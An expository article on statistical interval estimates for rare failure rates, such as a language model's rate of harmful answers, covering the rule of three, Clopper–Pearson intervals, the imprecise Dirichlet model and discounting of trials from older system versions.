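# Interval estimates of rare failure rates from few trials of a changing system

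## What can a few trials say about a rare failure?

Interval estimation of a rare failure rate means estimating how often a system could fail when its tests have produced few failures or none. Medical researchers face this problem in drug trials, where a serious side effect may affect one patient in several thousand, and engineers face it in equipment such as the protection systems of nuclear power plants. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, now face it when they try to measure how often a model will give a harmful answer, such as working instructions for a poison gas. Safety training has made such answers uncommon enough that an ordinary test may produce none. Developers also change their models often, so last month's results may describe a system no longer in use.

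A developer who runs 300 test conversations with a chatbot and finds no harmful output has observed a failure rate of zero, but the true rate may be higher. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 conversations has about a 74% chance of completing 300 without a failure. Reporting a single number would therefore mislead. The developer needs an interval estimate, which is a range of values for the rate, reported with its confidence level and assumptions, such as "below 1%, at 95% confidence, if the trials were independent."

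### What the developer is counting

A trial is one run of the system, in this case one conversation. A grader (a person, a program or another model) labels each trial as a failure or not. The failure rate, θ, is the probability that a trial sampled the way the tester specifies ends in the harmful output. If θ is 0.002, the developer can expect about two harmful conversations in every 1,000.

A failure rate depends on how the tester chooses to draw the trials. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a different set of prompts or a stricter scoring rule changes the harm rate even when the model stays the same. Some researchers, including Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, fix a single prompt and ask how often repeated answers to it are harmful. A developer who cares about the whole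 deployment instead draws a new input for each trial.

Those inputs should come from the operational profile, the probability distribution of inputs in actual use. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) takes the idea from software engineering, where the same program can be reliable for one group of users and unreliable for another. Suppose an assistant fails on 0.01% of programming questions and 1% of medical ones. If nine questions in ten are about programming and the rest are medical, its failure rate is about 0.11%. If the questions are split evenly, the same assistant's failure rate is about 0.5%.

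Trials are independent when, given the failure rate, the outcome of one does not change the probability that another fails. Conversations that each start in a fresh session, with separately drawn inputs, are nearly independent. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues limit their model to that case because memory or tool use can link the outcome of one task to the next. Thirty rewordings of each of ten prompts should not be counted as 300 independent trials, because the rewordings of each prompt form a cluster whose outcomes may be correlated.

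Observations are exchangeable when their joint probability does not depend on their order. If the developer ran 150 conversations on Tuesday and 150 on Thursday with an unchanged system, shuffling the results would lose no information, and old and new results would count equally. If the developer instead adjusted a safety filter on Wednesday and the failure rate fell from 1 in 500 to 1 in 5,000, the process is non-stationary, meaning that its failure rate changes over time, and the dates matter. The two days' conversations then tested different versions of the system, where a version is one fixed state of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), instructions, filters and tools.

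### Confidence intervals and credible intervals

Coverage is the long-run share of a method's intervals that contain the true value. Suppose 1,000 teams each run the same 300-conversation test on the same system and compute a 95% confidence interval. The method has its stated coverage if, in the long run, at least 95% of such intervals contain the true rate. The 95% describes the method. It is not the probability that a particular team's interval contains the true rate, because that interval either contains it or does not.

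A Bayesian credible interval gives the probability that θ lies within it, but the analyst must first choose a prior, a probability distribution that expresses beliefs about θ before the test. The analyst then updates the prior with the data to obtain a posterior. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) remark in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that people commonly misread confidence intervals as credible intervals.

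In the developer's case, the misreading gives the right figure under some priors but not others. With a prior that treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, 95% of the posterior lies below 0.99% after 300 clean trials, which matches the confidence limit derived below. The Beta(½, ½) prior, another standard choice, puts more of its weight near 0 and 1, and gives 0.64% for the same trials. With so few failures in the data, the prior has a considerable effect on the result, so some methods carry a set of priors through the calculation instead of choosing one.

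### The bound when no failure appears

The confidence limit for a clean test takes three lines of algebra. If each of n independent trials fails with probability θ, the chance that none fails is

(1 − θ)^n.

A high θ makes a clean test unlikely. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean test would have a probability of exactly 5%:

(1 − θ)^n = 0.05, and so θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − θ) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small θ, ln(1 − θ) is close to −θ, so the limit is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur credits the formal version to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

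| Trials, all clean (n) | 95% upper limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n) | Rule of three, 3/n | Chance that a system failing once in 10,000 trials passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% | 97% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% | 74% |
| about 3 million | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 0.0001% | practically nil |

So the developer with 300 clean conversations can claim a rate below 1%, and lowering that limit tenfold takes ten times as many trials. People use the same formula whenever they audit for an event that has not happened yet. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) applies it to false alarms from detectors of machine-written text, and reports that an auditor needs 2,995 clean documents to put the limit below 0.1%.

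A test of 1,000 trials falls between the first two rows of the table. A system that fails once in 10,000 trials has about a 90% chance of passing that test without a failure, but it would fail about 1,000 times in 10 million uses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that evaluation sets hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. This difference in scale alone can cause a test to miss failures, even when its inputs come from exactly the same distribution as those in deployment.

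Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a single pass over a benchmark can miss rare failures. They put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models, first taking one answer per request and then 10,000. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests in the single pass, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them when sampled 10,000 times per request. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. A judge model labelled the answers, so some of the rare failures may be its mistakes. These percentages count requests with at least one harmful answer, so they are not failure rates in the sense of θ. Still, they are a reason not to treat one refusal as proof that a model always refuses. Because sampling on this scale takes a lot of compute, the paper also presents a less demanding method, which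 samples from a deliberately unsafe copy of the model and reweights the results.

A small test can still give useful evidence about common failures, but it gives very little about rare ones. Kaur compares how probable a clean result is under two candidate rates, one twice the other. With 520 prompts, the size of the well-known benchmark AdvBench, a clean result is only about 7% as probable at a failure rate of 1% as at 0.5%, so it is strong evidence for the lower rate. But a clean result is 77% as probable at 0.1% as at 0.05%, so it hardly supports a developer's claim to have halved a failure rate of 0.1%.

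The bound also assumes that the tester chose n in advance and ran the test once. A system that fails 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance of passing a 300-trial test with no failures, just within the 5% allowed. If the tester runs the test three times and reports only the best result, the chance of at least one run with no failures rises to 14%. *Two Conformal Constructions* notes that a tester who uses the outcomes to decide when to stop needs a different, sequential procedure. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, count this in favour of Bayesian methods, since a posterior stays valid when earlier results guide the choice of the next trial. However, the posterior is valid only given the prior, which matters most when failures are scarce.

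A developer who looks for several kinds of harm at once should also raise the limit. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) gives the simplest correction, which replaces −ln(0.05)/n with ln(M/0.05)/n for M categories. If the developer checks the 300 conversations for ten kinds of harm and finds none, the limit that holds for all ten at once is about 1.8%, compared with 1% for a single kind.

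### When one failure appears

Suppose instead that a test of 1,000 trials produces one failure. The usual exact method for estimating the failure rate is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. It inverts binomial tests by keeping every candidate rate at which the observed number of failures, x, would not be surprising. For a two-sided 95% interval, the lower limit is the rate at which x or more failures would have a probability of 2.5%, and the upper limit is the rate at which x or fewer would have that probability.

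With x = 1 and n = 1,000, the lower limit solves

1 − (1 − θ)^1000 = 0.025,

which gives θ ≈ 0.0025%. The upper limit has to allow for two outcomes, no failure and exactly one:

(1 − θ)^1000 + 1000 × θ × (1 − θ)^999 = 0.025.

There is no simple formula for θ, but solving numerically gives θ ≈ 0.56%. At that rate, a test with no failures has a probability of about 0.4% and a test with exactly one failure about 2.1%, which add up to the 2.5%. The observed rate is 0.1%, and the interval around it runs from one failure in 40,000 trials to one in 180. The single failure proves that the rate is above zero, but the upper end of the interval is about 220 times the lower end.

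Software usually computes the two limits as quantiles of beta distributions. The lower limit is the 2.5% point of Beta(x, n − x + 1), and the upper limit is the 97.5% point of Beta(x + 1, n − x). *Optimal finite-copy readout of three-qubit entanglement with state retention* (2026), a quantum physics paper, gives the limits in this form for its own counts. Bayesians use the same family of distributions for their posteriors, so the two kinds of interval are more similar than their definitions suggest.

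Clopper–Pearson is attractive because it guarantees coverage. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proves that the one-sided lower limit has at least the stated coverage for every number of trials and every true rate, without a large-sample approximation. Because counts are whole numbers, coverage usually exceeds 95% rather than matching it exactly. Bowyer and colleagues consider the interval too wide in practice and recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is approximate. The extra width seems acceptable for a safety claim, because an upper limit on the failure rate does less damage if it is somewhat too high than if it is too low.

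Two details cause confusion when people compare reports. The two-sided interval allows only 2.5% error on the upper side, so for a clean test its upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/n). For 300 trials that is 1.22%, compared with 0.99% for the one-sided limit. The lower limit of a clean test is zero, however many trials there were. Nazeri and colleagues saw this when they sampled answers to one prompt at two settings of "temperature", which controls how random a model's output is. At 0.7 they saw no harmful answers, and the lower limit stayed at zero. At 1.0 they saw four, and the limits jumped each time one appeared.

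### Why the everyday formulas collapse

Many evaluation reports use a simpler method, the normal approximation. The interval is the observed rate p plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With no failures, p and the standard error are both zero, so the interval is [0, 0], which implies that the system certainly never fails. With one failure in 1,000 trials, the interval runs from −0.10% to 0.30%. The lower end is impossible, and the upper end is about half the exact value.

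The bootstrap also breaks down when no failures are observed, but for a different reason. It draws new samples from the observed data, with replacement, and measures how much the estimate varies between them. If the data are 300 zeros, every new sample is also 300 zeros, so the estimate never varies.

Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) report this collapse in the diagnostics of *Scoring What Matters*, a paper on comparing successive checkpoints of a language model (saved states from its training) more efficiently. They count differences between two checkpoints' answers, so an all-zero sample is one in which no difference appeared. The bootstrap and the Student interval, a small-sample relative of the normal one, can then both shrink to [0, 0], while the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the probability of a difference remains at 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or 5.6% for 64 draws. Zhang and colleagues caution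 that [0, 0] is correct when the true value is zero, and that their simulations used made-up distributions with known means and so do not measure coverage on real models. But the collapse follows from the algebra without any simulation, and the same algebra applies to counts of harmful outputs.

The normal interval collapses to [0, 0] when a test has no failures, and this does more harm the rarer the failure is. If the true rate is 0.1%, a test of 300 trials has no failures 74% of the time. The interval then excludes the true rate, so coverage is at most 26%. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues with 100 trials, 95% normal intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, but those simulations drew the true rate evenly from between 0 and 1, so few of the rates were low.

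### Few new trials, many old ones

An exact method fixes the problem with the formula but doesn't make up for the shortage of trials. Developers who update a system regularly also have data from tests of earlier versions. Suppose a developer has run 300 conversations on each of ten successive versions and seen no failures. Pooling all 3,000 trials gives an upper limit of 0.10% on the failure rate, compared with 0.99% from the latest version's 300 trials alone.

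The pooled figure is valid only if all ten versions share one failure rate. If the tenth update raised the rate to 0.5%, there would still be a 22% chance of seeing no failures in the final 300 trials, and the pooled limit would then be five times too low. Discarding the first 2,700 trials avoids that error, but it ignores any evidence they provide about the tenth version, which may differ from the ninth by one line of instructions. The developer faces this problem after every update, with few trials of the current version and many of earlier versions that may have behaved differently.

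## How does the imprecise Dirichlet model produce an interval?

The imprecise Dirichlet model (IDM) is a Bayesian method that uses a set of priors instead of a single prior. Walley proposed it in *Inferences from Multinomial Data* (1996) for counted outcomes about which the analyst has no prior information. In his standard example, someone draws a few marbles from a bag of marbles of unknown colours and must estimate the probability that the next one will be red. A developer who counts harmful and harmless outputs has the same problem with two categories.

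### Why one prior is not enough

Statisticians have proposed several "uninformative" priors for an analyst who knows nothing about a rate in advance, but these priors give different estimates when failures are scarce. After 300 clean conversations, the uniform prior gives an expected failure rate of 1/302, or 0.33%. The Beta(½, ½) prior gives half that, 0.17%. Haldane's prior, the limit of a beta distribution as both of its parameters shrink to zero, gives exactly 0%, and would do so after even one clean conversation. Bernard's tutorial *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2006) objects that this prior is "too data-glued".

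The disagreement grows with the number of categories. Suppose the developer sorts harmful outputs into ten kinds, which makes eleven categories with the harmless one. A uniform prior over eleven categories is equivalent to one imaginary observation in each, so ten of the eleven imaginary observations are harmful. After the same 300 clean conversations, the expected rate of harm is 10/311, or 3.2%, almost ten times the earlier figure, even though only the labels have changed.

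Walley therefore proposed an invariance principle, which states that conclusions should not depend on how the analyst divides up the possible outcomes. With a bag of unknown marbles, for example, the analyst cannot list the colours in advance. According to Bernard, Haldane's prior is the only one of the usual candidates that satisfies the principle, but it produces absurd certainty.

### From one prior to a set of priors

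A Dirichlet distribution is a probability distribution over a list of rates that add up to 1, such as the shares of each colour in the bag. With two categories it reduces to the beta distribution, which the analyst can write as

Beta(st, s(1 − t)).

Here t is the failure rate the analyst expects before the test, and s, the prior strength, is the number of imaginary observations the prior counts as. For instance, s = 2 and t = ½ mean one imaginary failure and one imaginary success, which gives the uniform prior.

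The density of this prior is proportional to θ^(st − 1) × (1 − θ)^(s(1 − t) − 1). The probability of x failures in n trials is proportional to θ^x × (1 − θ)^(n − x). Bayes' rule multiplies the two expressions, so the exponents add, and the posterior is

Beta(x + st, n − x + s(1 − t)).

Updating therefore means adding the real counts to the imaginary ones. The expected failure rate after the test is

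(x + st)/(n + s),

which is an average of the observed rate x/n, with weight n, and the prior guess t, with weight s. In a clean test x is zero and the expression becomes st/(n + s). Doubling the guess then doubles the estimate, however many trials there were.

The IDM keeps s fixed and lets t take every value between 0 and 1. The expected rate is lowest as t approaches 0, where all the imaginary observations are successes, and highest as t approaches 1, where they are all failures:

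x/(n + s) ≤ expected failure rate ≤ (x + s)/(n + s).

The width of this range is s/(n + s). It equals 1 before any data arrive, so the model initially places no constraint on the expected rate. The width falls to 1/2 when n reaches s.

In Walley's marble example, six draws give blue, green, blue, blue, green and red, so x = 1 for red and n = 6. The expected rate is also the probability that the next draw is red. This probability lies between 1/7 and 2/7 with s = 1, and between 1/8 and 3/8 with s = 2.

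The same set of priors bounds the probability of any claim about θ. The lower probability is the claim's smallest posterior probability under any prior in the set, and the upper probability is the largest. After 300 trials with no failures and s = 1, the claim "the failure rate is below 0.5%" has a lower probability of 78% and an upper probability of 100%. With s = 2, the lower probability falls to 44%.

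### The expected rate and the 95% limit

The range of expected rates is different from a 95% interval. A 95% upper limit is a value that θ stays below with at least 95% probability under every prior in the set. The most pessimistic prior sets this limit at the 95% point of Beta(x + s, n − x). The most optimistic prior sets the lower limit, which comes from Beta(x, n − x + s) and is zero when there are no failures.

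For 300 clean trials and s = 1, the upper limit is the same 0.99% as before. For s = 2 the equation to solve is

(1 − θ)^300 × (1 + 300θ) = 0.05,

and the limit is about 1.57%.

| Clean trials | Highest expected rate, s = 1 | Highest expected rate, s = 2 | 95% upper limit, s = 1 | 95% upper limit, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.2% | 6.3% | 9.5% | 14.4% |
| 300 | 0.33% | 0.66% | 0.99% | 1.57% |
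| 3,000 | 0.033% | 0.067% | 0.10% | 0.16% |

A developer would be badly wrong to report "between 0 and 0.33%" as a 95% interval. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5% produces no failures in 300 trials 22% of the time, and the range then excludes the true rate. Over all possible results, coverage is only 34% with s = 1, because the range contains 0.5% only if the test produces exactly one failure. With s = 2, coverage is 56%, because the range contains 0.5% after either zero failures or one.

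Coverage is this low because the range shows only how much the posterior average varies between priors, and leaves out the spread of each posterior around its average. Hutter (2009), in *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, calls the range of expected values a robust interval, and reserves "robust credible interval" for one that contains the unknown quantity with the stated probability under every prior. He also reports Walley's advice to use lower probabilities for inference and lower expected values for decisions. So a developer choosing between two filters could compare ranges of expected rates, but one who wants to claim that a rate is below 1% needs the upper credible limit.

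Hutter shows that, for a one-sided limit, taking the worst limit over all the priors gives the tightest valid answer. For two-sided intervals, joining the separate intervals is safe but gives a somewhat wider range than necessary. For example, normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means from −1 to 1 have 95% intervals that together stretch from about −3 to 3, but the interval from −2.65 to 2.65 already holds at least 95% of each distribution. The extra width hardly matters for a safety claim, which usually concerns only the upper limit.

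### Why s = 1 gives the Clopper–Pearson limits

With s = 1, the two limits come from Beta(x, n − x + 1) and Beta(x + 1, n − x). The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the same distributions, so the IDM and this exact frequentist method give identical intervals. For the earlier case of one failure in 1,000 trials, setting s = 2 raises the upper end of the two-sided 95% interval from 0.56% to 0.72%.

A test with no failures in 300 trials shows why the methods agree. The most pessimistic prior leads to the posterior Beta(1, 300), under which the probability that θ exceeds some value u is (1 − u)^300. That is also the probability that a system with failure rate u passes all 300 trials. Solving (1 − u)^300 = 0.05 therefore gives both the value that θ exceeds with 5% posterior probability and the frequentist limit, which is the failure rate at which a system has a 5% chance of passing every trial.

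Bernard traces the connection to a 1964 paper by Thatcher, published more than thirty years before Walley's. Thatcher wanted a prior whose limits for future counts would match the confidence limits. The upper limits matched only under Beta(1, 0) and the lower limits only under Beta(0, 1), so no single prior could match both. He suggested dropping the requirement for a single prior. The two priors he found are the extremes of the IDM with s = 1.

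The IDM interval with s = 1 also contains the p-values that different frequentist tests give. Bernard takes ten trials with eight successes and asks whether the true success rate could be one half or less. The p-value depends on whether the tester planned to stop after ten trials, eight successes or two failures, and on whether results exactly as extreme as the observed one count. The possible p-values range from 1.1% to 5.5%, so two statisticians using a 5% threshold can reach opposite conclusions from the same data. The three priors described above give 2.0% (Haldane), 2.6% (Beta(½, ½)) and 3.3% (uniform). With s = 1, the IDM gives a lower probability of 1.1% and an upper probability of 5.5%, so its interval contains all of these answers.

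According to Bernard, Walley proved more generally in 2002 that the limits with s = 1 are valid under any monotone stopping rule, meaning a rule that would still end the test if there had been one more success or one more failure. "Stop after 300 trials" and "stop at the first failure" both qualify. "Continue until the upper limit is below 1%" does not, because 300 successes would end the test, but one additional failure would raise the limit to 1.57% and the test would continue. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a developer who keeps testing until the result looks good.

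### Splitting harm into more categories

Merging categories in a Dirichlet distribution adds their imaginary observations together and leaves the total at s. In the IDM, ten kinds of harm can together hold anywhere from none to all of the s imaginary observations, and so can a single "harmful" category. With s = 1, the highest expected rate of harm after 300 clean trials is therefore 0.33%, whether the developer uses one label for harm or ten. Under the uniform prior, switching from one label to ten raised the estimate from 0.33% to 3.2%.

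The 95% limit on all harm also stays at 0.99%. In the previous section, correcting for ten categories of harm raised the joint limit to 1.8%. That correction is unnecessary when no kind of harm has appeared, because if the combined rate is below 0.99%, the rate of each kind is too. The correction is useful when some kinds have appeared and the developer wants a joint limit on the others.

### Failure rates of power lines

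Electrical engineers have also used the IDM where failures are scarce, though the scarcity has a different cause. An overhead power line rarely fails in any given hour, and its failure rate depends on weather, load and age, so records contain few failures under any particular set of conditions. *Interval Estimation for Conditional Failure Rates of Transmission Lines with Limited Samples* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2016) studied two lines in one region, five and ten years old, with average failure rates of 0.027% and 0.042% per hour. The records held 40 failures in all.

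Yang and colleagues used the IDM with s = 1 to estimate the share of failures that happened under each condition. Of the 40 failures, 21 happened above 26 °C, so the expected share is between 21/41 and 22/41, or 51% to 54%. Data on hours without a failure were plentiful, and only 23% of those hours were above 26 °C, so heat counts as evidence of a higher failure rate.

A credal network then combined temperature, wind, rain, lightning, load and snow. A credal network is a Bayesian network (a diagram of which variables depend on which) in which some of the probabilities are intervals. The calculation applies Bayes' rule to every combination of the intervals' end points and keeps the lowest and highest answers. For comparison, Yang and colleagues ran an ordinary Bayesian network with two sets of prior weights.

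| Conditions in the next hour | Failure rate from single priors (two choices) | Range from the credal network |
|---|---|---|
| Newer line, thunderstorm, 30 °C, strong wind, 95% load | 2.19% and 2.05% | 1.85% to 2.38% |
| Newer line, 15 °C, light wind, load below 45% | 0.0012% and 0.0013% | 0.0009% to 0.0019% |
| Older line, same storm and load | 3.37% and 3.15% | 2.85% to 3.66% |

The credal ranges contain the answers from both sets of weights. They are relatively wider where failures are scarcer, with an upper end 1.3 times the lower end in the storm and 2.2 times in mild weather. The same calculation can include uncertain forecasts. When the strong wind in the third case had only a 70% chance of arriving, the range fell to between 2.05% and 2.65%.

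These ranges understate the engineers' uncertainty because they come from expected values. An exact 95% interval for 21 failures out of 40 would run from about 36% to nearly 69%, not from 51% to 54%. The calculation also used an exact number for each line's average failure rate. A rate of 0.027% over three years, or about 26,000 hours, amounts to roughly seven failures. The Clopper–Pearson interval for seven failures in that many hours runs from 0.011% to 0.055%, a fivefold range that the credal network did not include.

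The same problem affects the comparison with other methods. Yang and colleagues generated trials with a 1% failure rate and computed four intervals as the data accumulated. The normal interval again gave no meaningful result until both outcomes had occurred. The chi-square interval, which treats failures as a Poisson count with no maximum, put the upper limit above 100% for the first three trials. The IDM's range of expected rates was the narrowest throughout, which Yang and colleagues treat as an advantage. But they compared it with 95% intervals, which are meant to cover the failure rate itself and not just its expected value. After 25 trials without a failure, the upper end of the range is 3.8%, while the two-sided 95% upper limit is 13.7% from the IDM and 14.8% from the chi-square method.

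The fair comparison is between those last two figures, and the IDM has a small advantage. Yang and colleagues found that the IDM's 95% interval was clearly tighter than the chi-square interval below about 25 trials. After 300 trials without a failure, the two are almost the same (1.22% against 1.23%). The main benefit of the IDM for such data is that it always gives a possible answer, even when there are no failures.

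### How large should s be?

Nothing in the model favours one value of s over another. The analyst learns too quickly as s approaches zero, where the IDM turns into Haldane's prior, and learns nothing as s grows without limit. Bernard recommends s = 1 or s = 2, though he says the question is not settled. For two categories, the match with Clopper–Pearson and the inclusion of the common priors favour s = 1. He prefers s = 2 for problems with many categories. In his example of estimating the average of a numerical score, s must be at least 2 for the set to include a prior roughly uniform over the possible averages.

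Yang and colleagues chose s = 1 because their variables had only two or three states. They compared values from 1 to 2 and concluded that the effect of s fades quickly as data accumulate. The effect on the interval's width does fade. At 40 observations, doubling s from 1 to 2 widens the interval from 2.4 to 4.8 percentage points, and at 3,000 the difference is negligible beside a rate of, say, 30%.

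When a test for a rare failure rate produces no failures, more trials lower the upper limits for both s = 1 and s = 2, but the limit with s = 2 stays about 1.6 times the limit with s = 1. Bernard makes a related point against the common claim that all reasonable priors agree once n is large. After 100 trials without a failure, with s = 1, the probability that the failure rate exceeds 0.1% lies anywhere between 0 and 0.905. A system failing at exactly that rate would pass the test 90.5% of the time, so the test can barely distinguish between higher and lower rates.

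Walley's defence is that every interval with s = 2 contains the corresponding interval with s = 1, so a larger s makes a claim more cautious without contradicting the result for a smaller s. For two categories, s = 1 also has the coverage guarantee of Clopper–Pearson. That seems a good enough reason to use it as the default for counts of harmful outputs, with s = 2 as a stricter check. The developer should choose s before seeing the results, because 300 trials without a harmful output meet a target of 1% with s = 1 but miss it with s = 2.

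### Does using many priors make the answer more robust?

Cattaneo (2013), in *On the Robustness of Imprecise Probability Methods*, uses a bet to dispute a claim often made by supporters of these methods, that they are robust, meaning that small changes in the assumptions don't change the conclusions much. Six of seven trials have succeeded, and a gambler must take one side of a bet on the eighth. Backing success wins one unit if the trial succeeds and loses four if it fails. Backing failure loses one unit if the trial succeeds and wins four if it fails. Backing success is therefore better only if the probability of success is above 80%.

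Ordinary priors disagree about this bet. Beta(½, ½) puts the probability of success at 81%, so the gambler should back success, and the uniform prior puts it at 78%, so the gambler should back failure. The IDM gives 75% to 87.5% with s = 1, and 67% to 89% with s = 2. Both intervals include 80%, so the gambler needs a further rule. A common one is to choose the side with the better worst-case expected payoff:

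| | Backing success, worst case | Backing failure, worst case | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | −0.25 | −0.38 | success |
| s = 2 | −0.67 | −0.44 | failure |

The gambler's decision changes between the two recommended values of s, just as it did between the two ordinary priors. Nested intervals don't prevent this, because the gambler has to pick a side. A rule that lets the gambler decline to choose would give the same answer for both values, but Cattaneo points out that a Bayesian could also be allowed to decline. He concludes that imprecise methods are in general no more robust than Bayesian ones.

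Cattaneo also argues that the set of priors is itself a choice, even when t ranges over everything from 0 to 1, because an analyst could reasonably leave out values very close to 0 and 1. The choice matters a great deal for rare failures because the upper limit comes from the prior with t near 1, and hardly anyone expects a safety-trained chatbot to fail nearly every time. If the developer allowed only values of t up to 0.1, the highest expected rate after 300 clean trials would fall from 0.33% to 0.033%, with no new evidence.

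The best reply to Cattaneo's objection is that the extreme prior is included for its consequences and need not describe anyone's beliefs. With s = 1, this prior makes the upper limit agree with Clopper–Pearson, and removing it would remove the coverage guarantee. The objection still applies to decisions based on expected rates, which have no such guarantee. Cattaneo grants that conclusions from a larger set of priors may be more credible because they rest on fewer assumptions, but argues that credibility is different from robustness. He also notes that the IDM is very sensitive to other parts of the statistical model, and its results can become useless if the grader makes mistakes.

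### Predicting the next outcome without a prior

*Learning from multinomial data* (Coolen and Augustin, 2005) offers an alternative called nonparametric predictive inference, which has neither a prior nor a value of s. It uses a wheel with a spinning arrow, where each category occupies one unbroken segment of unknown size. The n observations are lines that cut the wheel into n equal slices, and the next observation is equally likely to land in any slice. A slice between two lines of the same category must belong to that category, while a slice between lines of different categories could belong to either one or to a category not yet observed.

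The lower probability of a category is the share of slices that must belong to it, and the upper probability is the share that could. For a named category that has never appeared, the interval is 0 to 1/n. After 300 clean trials, the probability that the next conversation fails is between 0 and 0.333%, and the IDM with s = 1 gives almost the same upper bound, 0.332%. The two methods differ more after one failure in 1,000 trials. The wheel gives 0 to 0.2%, because a single line encloses no slice, and the IDM gives 0.1% to 0.2%.

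Coolen and Augustin list several objections to the IDM that their method avoids. If the first trial is a failure, the IDM with s = 1 puts the probability that the second also fails at 1/2 or more, which seems a lot to conclude from one observation. The IDM also ignores how varied the observations have been. Suppose a developer finds ten failures in 300 trials. The next trial seems much more likely to show a new kind of failure if all ten are of different kinds than if all ten are the same. With s = 1, the IDM puts that probability at no more than 0.33% in both cases. The wheel gives an upper probability of 3.7% for ten different kinds and 0.67% for one repeated kind.

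The wheel's intervals depend on which categories the analyst records, so they lack the invariance that Walley wanted. Suppose the four marbles drawn so far are red, yellow, blue and white. If the analyst records all four colours, the wheel gives a probability between 0 and 1 that the next marble is red or yellow. If the analyst records only "red or yellow" and "other", the wheel gives 1/4 to 3/4. The IDM with s = 1 gives 2/5 to 3/5 either way. Coolen and Augustin accept the difference because, they argue, a more detailed record needs more data to support conclusions about each category. *Multinomial nonparametric predictive inference with sub-categories* (Coolen and Augustin, 2007) extended the method to sub-categories, so that an analyst can draw consistent conclusions at different levels of detail.

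The wheel's more serious limitation for a developer is that it predicts observations and does not estimate θ. It can bound the probability that the next conversation fails, but it gives no 95% limit on the failure rate. Coolen and Augustin acknowledge that the IDM allows a far wider range of inferences and makes it easier to include prior knowledge. Their method is a useful check when there are many kinds of failure, but the IDM is better suited to a claim such as "the failure rate is below 1%".

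Both methods assume that past and future observations are exchangeable, so neither makes it safe to pool trials from different versions. Discounting old trials makes n smaller, which widens the interval.

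## What does discounting old observations do to the interval?

Discounting counts each old trial as only a fraction of an observation. If a developer gives half weight to 2,700 trials of earlier versions, they count as 1,350 trials. The interval becomes wider because the effective number of trials is smaller, and it depends more on recent results.

No published paper appears to apply a discounted IDM to rates of harmful output. The method combines parts that researchers developed for other purposes, such as rating sellers in online markets and reusing data from earlier clinical trials.

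### The algorithm

The developer stores two numbers, the discounted number of failures X and the discounted sample size N, which both start at zero. The developer also chooses a discount factor λ between 0 and 1 before testing begins. For each new trial, the developer then does the following:

1. Multiply X and N by λ.
2. Add 1 to N, and add 1 to X if the trial was a failure.
3. Use X and N in the IDM formulas in place of x and n.

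The expected failure rate then lies between X/(N + s) and (X + s)/(N + s), and the 95% upper limit is the 95th percentile of Beta(X + s, N − X). Beta distributions allow fractional counts, so the formulas need no other change.

Suppose λ is 0.9 and three trials give a harmless output, a failure and another harmless output. N goes from 1 to 1.9 to 2.71, and X goes from 0 to 1 to 0.9. With s = 1, the expected failure rate is between 24% and 51%, compared with 25% to 50% without discounting.

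A trial followed by k others has weight λ^k, so the order of the results matters and the developer no longer assumes that the trials are exchangeable. With λ = 0.99, after 300 trials, a failure in the first trial counts as 0.05 of a failure and one in the last trial counts as a whole failure.

The updating rule comes from reputation systems, which score buyers and sellers from the ratings they receive. In *The Beta Reputation System*, Jøsang and Ismail (2002) used counts of positive and negative feedback to set a beta distribution, and multiplied old feedback by a "forgetting factor" because a seller's behavior may change. ElSalamouny (2009) points out that without such a factor, the beta model assumes that each person's probability of behaving well never changes.

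Jøsang and Haller (2007), in *Dirichlet Reputation Systems*, extended the method to ratings with several levels. Their score for a level is

(R + Ca)/(C + total R),

where R is the discounted number of ratings at that level, C is a constant (usually 2), and a is the base rate, the score before any ratings arrive. C and a have the same roles as s and t in the IDM. Jøsang and Haller choose one base rate, but letting a take every value from 0 to 1 turns their score into the IDM's range of expected rates.

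*On evaluating stream learning algorithms* has an aim closer to the developer's. It recommends forgetting mechanisms, including fading factors, for estimating the error rate of programs that keep learning from a stream of data.

### What the weights mean

Multiplying counts by 0.99 may look arbitrary, but it is equivalent to using a power prior, a standard method for reusing old data. Ibrahim and Chen introduced it in 2000. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, gives the definition as

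power prior ∝ (likelihood of the old data)^a × initial prior,

where a is between 0 and 1. Setting a = 0 discards the old data, and a = 1 pools them with the new data at full weight.

Raising the likelihood of x failures in n old trials, θ^x × (1 − θ)^(n − x), to the power a gives θ^(ax) × (1 − θ)^(a(n − x)), which is the likelihood of ax failures in an trials. Discounting the counts and discounting the likelihood are therefore the same operation. The discounted IDM uses each of its priors in turn as the initial prior, which produces the set of posteriors

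Beta(X + st, N − X + s(1 − t)), for every t between 0 and 1.

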